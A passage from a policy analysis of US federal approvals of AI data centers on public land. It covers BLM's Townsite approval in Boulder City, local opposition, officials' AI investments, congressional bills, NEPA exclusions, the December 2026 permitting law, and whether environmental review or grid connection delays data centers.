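Groetzinger questions whether BLM can grant rights-of-way for data centers at all. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act (FLPMA) lists the permitted uses, including pipelines, power plants, transmission lines, communications, roads and railroads, but not data centers. BLM would probably have to rely on the list's final, general category, which covers other systems or facilities "which are in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that a data center mainly benefits private companies, and that no court has applied this category to such a project on public land.

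BLM can separately issue leases and permits for commercial uses under section 302 of the same law, and has done so for marinas, farms, recreation businesses and equipment yards. The choice between a right-of-way and a lease mattered at Townsite because the developer already had a right-of-way for its solar plant and only needed BLM to amend it, while a lease would have required a new authorization.

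BLM can reasonably answer that "public interest" is a broad phrase, and that private companies own many of the pipelines and power plants the law plainly allows. The administration could argue that AI computing is important to national security and the economy, as both Biden and Trump have said. BLM might also try to classify data centers as communications facilities, though that seems harder because much of their work is computing rather than carrying signals.

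I think the critics' reading is more natural. Most of the listed uses move something across land or supply a public service, while a large commercial building looks more like the projects BLM already leases land for. But judges often defer to BLM on how it uses public land, and the Townsite stay reportedly rested on NEPA, so the question remains open.

Even if this argument succeeded, BLM could still allow data centers on public land by offering leases, since Trump's order does not require it to use rights-of-way. In the meantime, developers would risk having a court cancel a right-of-way after they had spent heavily on a site.

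### Getting around local refusal

Groetzinger calls Townsite's move to federal land "an end run around the community". But the developer applied to BLM about six months before the planning commission voted, so it was not simply reacting to a refusal by the city. The city council, which had the final say on the lease, never voted.

Still, the federal option let the developer drop the city's process when it was going badly. Las Vegas Weekly's *Boulder City residents rally against data center* reported in June that the developer might use the federal site if the council said no. Once BLM gave its approval, the developer no longer needed the council's.

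Other Nevada towns could face the same problem, because the federal government manages about 80% of the state's land. Boulder City also asked its residents to vote in November 2026 on whether to allow data centers on some city-owned land in Eldorado Valley, but the vote could not bind BLM.

The city would have felt many of the effects. Its officials said the site would receive local utilities and emergency services. Boulder City could have negotiated rent and conditions as the landlord if the site were on city land, but BLM is the landlord on federal land.

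Supporters can reply that federal land belongs to the whole country. If every town could veto projects on nearby public land, it would be hard to build transmission lines, mines or solar farms that benefit people elsewhere. Cities also keep some influence. City attorney Brittany Walker said Boulder City could still regulate some aspects of the site. The developer also hoped to get water from the city's wastewater plant, though it had a backup plan to buy water from commercial suppliers within 50 miles.

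States have some power too. Governor Joe Lombardo said the developer could not transfer a tax break that Nevada had approved for the solar plant. A committee of state legislators has agreed to draft a bill for 2027 that would consider a statewide pause on data center projects and reduce their tax breaks.

BLM could have listened to Boulder City and still approved the project, so the argument against a local veto does not justify leaving the city out. Nada Culver, BLM's second-in-command under Biden, told Heatmap that consulting local governments before a decision "sits at the heart" of FLPMA.

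Mike Ford, who spent 25 years at BLM and led its public lands policy nationally, called the approval "unprecedented in my personal experience" in the Boulder City Review's *Loophole lets data center evade public’s scrutiny*. Some criticism has also come from the right. *Federal Land, Local Consequences* (2026), from the free-market think tank Nevada Policy, describes BLM as "answerable to no one locally".

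### Officials' investments

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum oversees BLM and has led the White House's AI push. He also has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies, according to the ProPublica investigation *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026). The range is wide because federal disclosure forms do not require exact values. Much of Burgum's wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded.

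Burgum said his financial reporting and ethics were "clean as a whistle". He said he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI and did not know the names of all the companies in the portfolio (Olalde, 2026, *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*).

One weakness of the estimate is that Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns on public lands, used companies' marketing materials to decide which investments counted as AI. Many software companies now advertise AI features, and some may gain little from new data centers. A stake in one of them is also a less direct interest than a stake in a company seeking BLM land would be.

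Burgum's answer addresses only part of the concern, because an official can disclose everything correctly and still benefit from a policy he promotes. ProPublica also found that hundreds of Trump appointees or their spouses had financial ties to AI companies or data center developers. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department said their appointees had followed lawyers' guidance.

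These investments make it more important for BLM to explain its decisions in public, which it failed to do for Townsite. They do not show that anyone approved the project for personal gain.

### How much land is at stake

A 2026 study by the US Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, found 91.3 million acres of public land that could be suitable for data centers, an area nearly the size of Montana. The government has not offered all of this land to developers.

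Actual demand is much smaller so far. By late October 2026 BLM had received at least 16 more data center proposals, according to Groetzinger. At 3,700 acres each, they would cover about 59,000 acres, or less than 0.1% of the land in the study.

BLM was reportedly considering whether to approve a 3,700-acre data center campus outside Twin Falls, Idaho, more than 40 times the size of Townsite. How BLM handles this proposal will be a better guide to the agency's approach than the national total, especially if it prepares a full study and asks for public comment before deciding.

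### Bills in Congress

Olalde reported in November that about a dozen Democrats in Congress want to limit or ban data centers on public land, or to investigate whether officials stand to profit from them. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada is working on a bill to regulate these projects. Representative Dina Titus, whose district includes Boulder City, has also planned a bill on BLM's data center approvals, according to E&E News. In July, Titus (2026) had written to BLM demanding "robust public consultation and transparency" when it considers data centers.

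The bills' chances improved in the November 2026 elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any bill introduced before then has to start again in the new Congress.

A ban is still unlikely to become law while Trump is president. It would undo part of his order, so he would probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A narrower bill requiring public comment and consultation with local governments would have a better chance, since some conservatives share those concerns.

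FLPMA defines "public lands" as land that BLM manages, so a ban using that definition would not cover Energy Department sites such as Paducah and Portsmouth.

Democrats can do more through investigations, which don't need Trump's signature. Cortez Masto sits on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and her office said she would use its oversight powers to address the lack of transparency around these projects. Once Democrats control the committees, they can call hearings and demand documents about how BLM approved Townsite and what it plans to do in Idaho.

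## How much review the exemptions remove, and whether review causes the delay

Critics say Trump's order lets agencies approve data centers with almost no environmental study, while supporters say such studies are a main reason the country builds too slowly. Counting the data centers that agencies have approved under each exemption would test the critics' claim. Testing the supporters' claim would require the dates on which particular data centers got their permits and their power, since whichever came last held up the opening. There are still few projects to count, and the rules changed again on December 3, 2026, when Trump signed a law limiting lawsuits over environmental reviews.

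### What agencies have exempted

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for categorical exclusions for data centers, as Journal-News' *With AI plan, Trump keeps chipping away at a foundational environmental law* reported. Agencies have since added several exclusions that could help these projects, though they wrote most of them with something else in mind:

- **Advanced reactors.** In February 2026 the Energy Department excluded the siting, construction, operation and decommissioning of advanced nuclear reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (February 2026)* (2026). The department must first find that the project sufficiently reduces the risk from a radioactive release, and the owners must show that they can manage the waste, the American Public Power Association explains.
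- **Work on air bases.** The Air Force adopted 16 Energy Department exclusions the same month. The Department of Energy's *Department of the Air Force Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026) lists them, and they include radio towers, stormwater controls and power lines.
- **Rural development.** In June the Energy Department took over exclusions that the Agriculture Department had written for its rural development programs (Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026)).
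- **New buildings.** In July it adopted a Coast Guard exclusion for new construction on land that meets a list of conditions (Department of Energy's *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026)).

The Coast Guard exclusion comes closest to covering a data center itself. The Department of Energy (2026) expects to use it for factories that make or recycle electric-vehicle batteries, so the department evidently thinks large industrial buildings can qualify. A single data center on one of its sites might qualify too, but a 1.8-gigawatt campus with its own gas plants would be much harder to fit. Agencies also have to set an exclusion aside in "extraordinary circumstances", when a normally harmless type of project could do serious harm in a particular place. They might have to consider whether the contaminated groundwater at Paducah is such a circumstance.

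The reactor exclusion could matter at Savannah River, where Amentum wants to add reactors later. It covers only the Energy Department's own decisions, so a reactor that needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would still go through that agency's process.

The public now has less say in creating exclusions. In April 2026 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) told agencies to record the data behind each new exclusion and announce the exclusion in the Federal Register. But CEQ (2026) said that NEPA does not require them to ask for comments. Agencies also rarely take comments when they apply an exclusion, so residents could have no chance to object either when it is created or when it is used.

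The Interior Department overhauled its NEPA rules in February 2026. Beatty Wozniak says the new rules give applicants more freedom to prepare their own environmental documents. This could speed up an environmental study without eliminating the study, although a developer has an interest in what it concludes.

BLM's one data center approval, at Townsite, relied on a determination of NEPA adequacy, a shortcut much older than the new exclusions. Those exclusions could remove a lot of review in the future, but their effect on data centers so far looks small.

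### Water permits, air permits and FAST-41

One of the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide wetland permits now explicitly covers AI data centers, according to the Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal site. It applies only to fills of up to half an acre. A company that stays under the limit can use it instead of getting an individual permit, which would require NEPA review. Large campuses will often exceed the limit. SB Energy's plans near Portsmouth, for example, involve streams and wetlands on more than 1,000 acres.

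SB Energy's request for help with its Corps permit is also the clearest case of a data center developer using FAST-41. The Compute Law Blog says the program saves roughly 18 months, a figure apparently taken from the program's own account of its achievements. That figure covers infrastructure projects in general and is weak evidence about data centers, many of which have no federal permit to speed up.

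The EPA launched a web page in December 2025 that collects air permit guidance, modeling tools and its past letters on data centers, TechInformed reported. The page may save applicants some time, but it does not change what the Clean Air Act requires. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Utility Dive that the White House was confident it could get the permitting reforms it most wanted through executive action, except on the Clean Air Act. The exception is a large one for data centers because the biggest campuses plan to run on gas.

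### The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision

Agencies also gained more freedom in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval because the federal study did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent and told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what a NEPA study covers and in how much detail.

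According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the decision, an agency need not consider the effects of separate projects if it finds them remote in time and place. An agency reviewing a power line to a data center could therefore leave out the effects of the gas fields that will supply the power plant. It would have more trouble leaving out the effects of a gas plant that the same developer is building on the same campus.

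The decision does not help an agency that has no relevant study to defend, as BLM found at Townsite 15 months later.

### What an executive order cannot waive

NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and FLPMA are acts of Congress, so a president cannot suspend them by order. Trump's order accordingly tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Its presumption that NEPA does not apply when federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's cost is only the administration's reading of the statute. A judge could still find that NEPA applied if, for example, an agency provided 40% of the money and controlled how the developer spent it.

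Opponents can challenge the new procedures themselves in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that courts can typically review changes to an agency's NEPA rules, including decisions to rescind them. A project with a federal exclusion may also still need a full study under state law, such as California's environmental review law.

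### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress can go further than a president. The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). Agencies would no longer have had to study effects that are speculative or "separate in time or place" from the project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. This change would have written much of *Seven County* into the statute.

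The Senate produced its own, broader bill instead, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, as recorded in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the main changes to lawsuits:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review. They previously had up to six years.
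- A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime.
- A court cannot issue a preliminary injunction (an early order to stop work) because of a possible NEPA violation alone.
- Only people who raised an issue during the public comment period can sue over it. This rule applies to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.

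The law also reduces the number of studies. According to *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026), which relays a Congressional Research Service analysis of the Senate bill, it narrows the definition of a major federal action and creates exclusions for certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. Another exclusion covers new wires on existing transmission lines (R Street Institute, *BAAJA Blast Part 2*, 2026). These examples cover infrastructure that data centers need, not the data centers themselves.

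For data centers on federal land, the limit on courts' powers probably matters more than the exclusions. Environmental groups have used NEPA to stop or pause projects on public land in Utah, including a highway. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (2026) says courts can no longer halt a project on NEPA grounds. But the Townsite stay came from Interior's appeals board, not a court. If the new limits bind only courts, opponents of other BLM projects will have a strong reason to go to the board first.

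The rule about comments could also cause trouble in cases like the Townsite data center, where BLM took no comments and so nobody could have objected in a comment period. Judges may soon have to decide who can sue in such a case. The law's supporters can respond that it also writes public comment into NEPA, as the Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) explains. How much this helps will depend on whether agencies must take comments when they use an exclusion or rely on an old study.

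Environmental groups disagreed about the bill. Some climate groups backed it because it should help connect wind and solar power to the grid. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), written before the Senate vote, praised those parts but objected to provisions that make many federal permits very hard to undo. According to the guide, there is no exception for a new administration that concludes its predecessor broke the law in granting a permit. The provisions would protect wind farms from a hostile president, but they would also make it hard for a later president to revoke the permit of a badly reviewed data center.

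Two proposals specific to data centers failed. Oregon's senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the final vote while seeking amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner's Protect American AI Act would have restricted lawsuits over data center permits, and Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how opponents stopped it. BAAJA now imposes similar restrictions on lawsuits over all kinds of projects. It is also meant to make data centers pay for the costs they add to the power system, which was voluntary under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

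Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so the law's full effect on the amount of review will not be clear for some time.

### Is review the bottleneck?

For most data centers it cannot be. They stand on private land and need no NEPA review, so an exemption saves them nothing.

Where NEPA does apply, full environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years from the start of the process to the agency's decision, and a quarter took more than six years, according to a Council on Environmental Quality study cited by TechInformed. Those reviews came before Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, so the average probably overstates how long a new one should take. The White House also gives 4.5 years as the average permitting review for an energy project. If that is the same figure, it describes only the longest type of review, which few projects need. Comparable national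 figures for the shorter environmental assessments are scarce.

Getting connected to the grid takes about as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found that the median power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from its connection request to operation, Joule Post reports. In the mid-Atlantic region served by the grid operator PJM, the wait exceeded eight years. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 gigawatts of power plants and storage had pending connection requests, nearly twice the capacity of every US power plant then running.

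These figures cover projects that supply power. A data center that buys from the grid makes a separate request to its utility, and waits vary widely by location. But delays to new power plants and lines can hold up data centers too. Developers who build their own plants avoid some of these delays but have to compete for gas turbines and large transformers, which manufacturers often take years to deliver.

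| Step | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Full impact statement** | 4.5 years on average | Federal projects of all kinds, before the 2023 limits |
| **Current NEPA limits** | 2 years for a statement, 1 year for an assessment | Legal limits, which agencies can extend |
| **Grid connection** | 4.5 years (median) | Power projects built in 2018–2024 |
| **Lawsuit over a wind or solar project** | 15 months longer to reach operation | Projects that had a full impact statement |
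| **Lawsuit decided by an appeals court** | 3.9 years of delay on average | Energy projects, 2013–2022 |
| **Appeal inside the Interior Department** | 12–24 months | Beatty Wozniak's advice to developers |

The time saved by removing a review depends on whether these waits overlap. Suppose an assessment takes one year and a grid connection takes four and a half. If the company starts both on the same day, abolishing the assessment would not open the data center any sooner. But if its lenders will not release money for the connection until it has a permit, the assessment delays the opening by a full year.

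The Energy Department's projects suggest that power supply is a tighter limit than environmental review. SB Energy has yet to finance or build the main gas plants at Portsmouth, and Paducah is not due to be finished until 2031. Exempting either campus from NEPA would not provide the power plants it still needs.

### The supporters' best reply

But environmental review can also delay a data center's power supply. A transmission line across federal land needs a NEPA review, and so does an interstate gas pipeline. If either is late, the data center waits for power, and the delay looks like a grid problem even when permitting caused it. Review also constrains data centers on federal land, where a company cannot start building without an agency's approval.

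Lawsuits add to the delay. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by the research group Resources for the Future of wind and solar projects that had completed full impact statements. Opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects in court. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others. Some of this gap may have other causes, since a wind farm that angers its neighbors is likely to face other problems.

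The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Cases that reach an appeals court are among the slowest, so a typical lawsuit should cause a shorter delay. Agencies lost more than a quarter of these challenges, which seems inconsistent with the House Natural Resources Committee's (2025) claim that NEPA has caused a rise in "frivolous litigation".

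Averages and counts of lawsuits also leave out what people do to avoid being sued. An agency may write a much longer study than it needs so that the study will survive in court, and a developer may drop a good site because a lawsuit there seems likely. BAAJA should reduce both problems, and its effect on the length of new studies will be a useful test of how large they were.

Latitude Media reported that opponents of the SPEED Act, including Earthjustice, called it a "persistent myth" that NEPA reviews are the main cause of permitting delays. Delays do have other causes. Critics of BAAJA told The Salt Lake Tribune that the bill does not address staff shortages at federal agencies, and a tighter deadline will not help much if agencies lack the staff to do the work. The evidence favors the opponents on data centers in general, but the supporters have a good case about those on federal land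 and about the lines and pipelines that serve all data centers.

### When skipping a study costs time

Townsite is the best evidence that too little review can also cause delay, because its developer has already waited longer than an assessment should take. Beatty Wozniak advises companies and their lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal of this kind. Given those figures, skipping a one-year study saves time on average only if the chance of a successful challenge is fairly low. That chance was high for the first data center on BLM land.

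If BAAJA means a court can no longer stop construction over a poor study, agencies and developers risk less by cutting corners, at least once they are past Interior's appeals board. Developers still have reasons to want a proper study, because a court can send a weak one back for more work and lenders may not like to finance a building in the meantime. Beatty Wozniak, whose clients are energy companies, draws the same lesson from Townsite: "Thorough NEPA analysis protects the permit."
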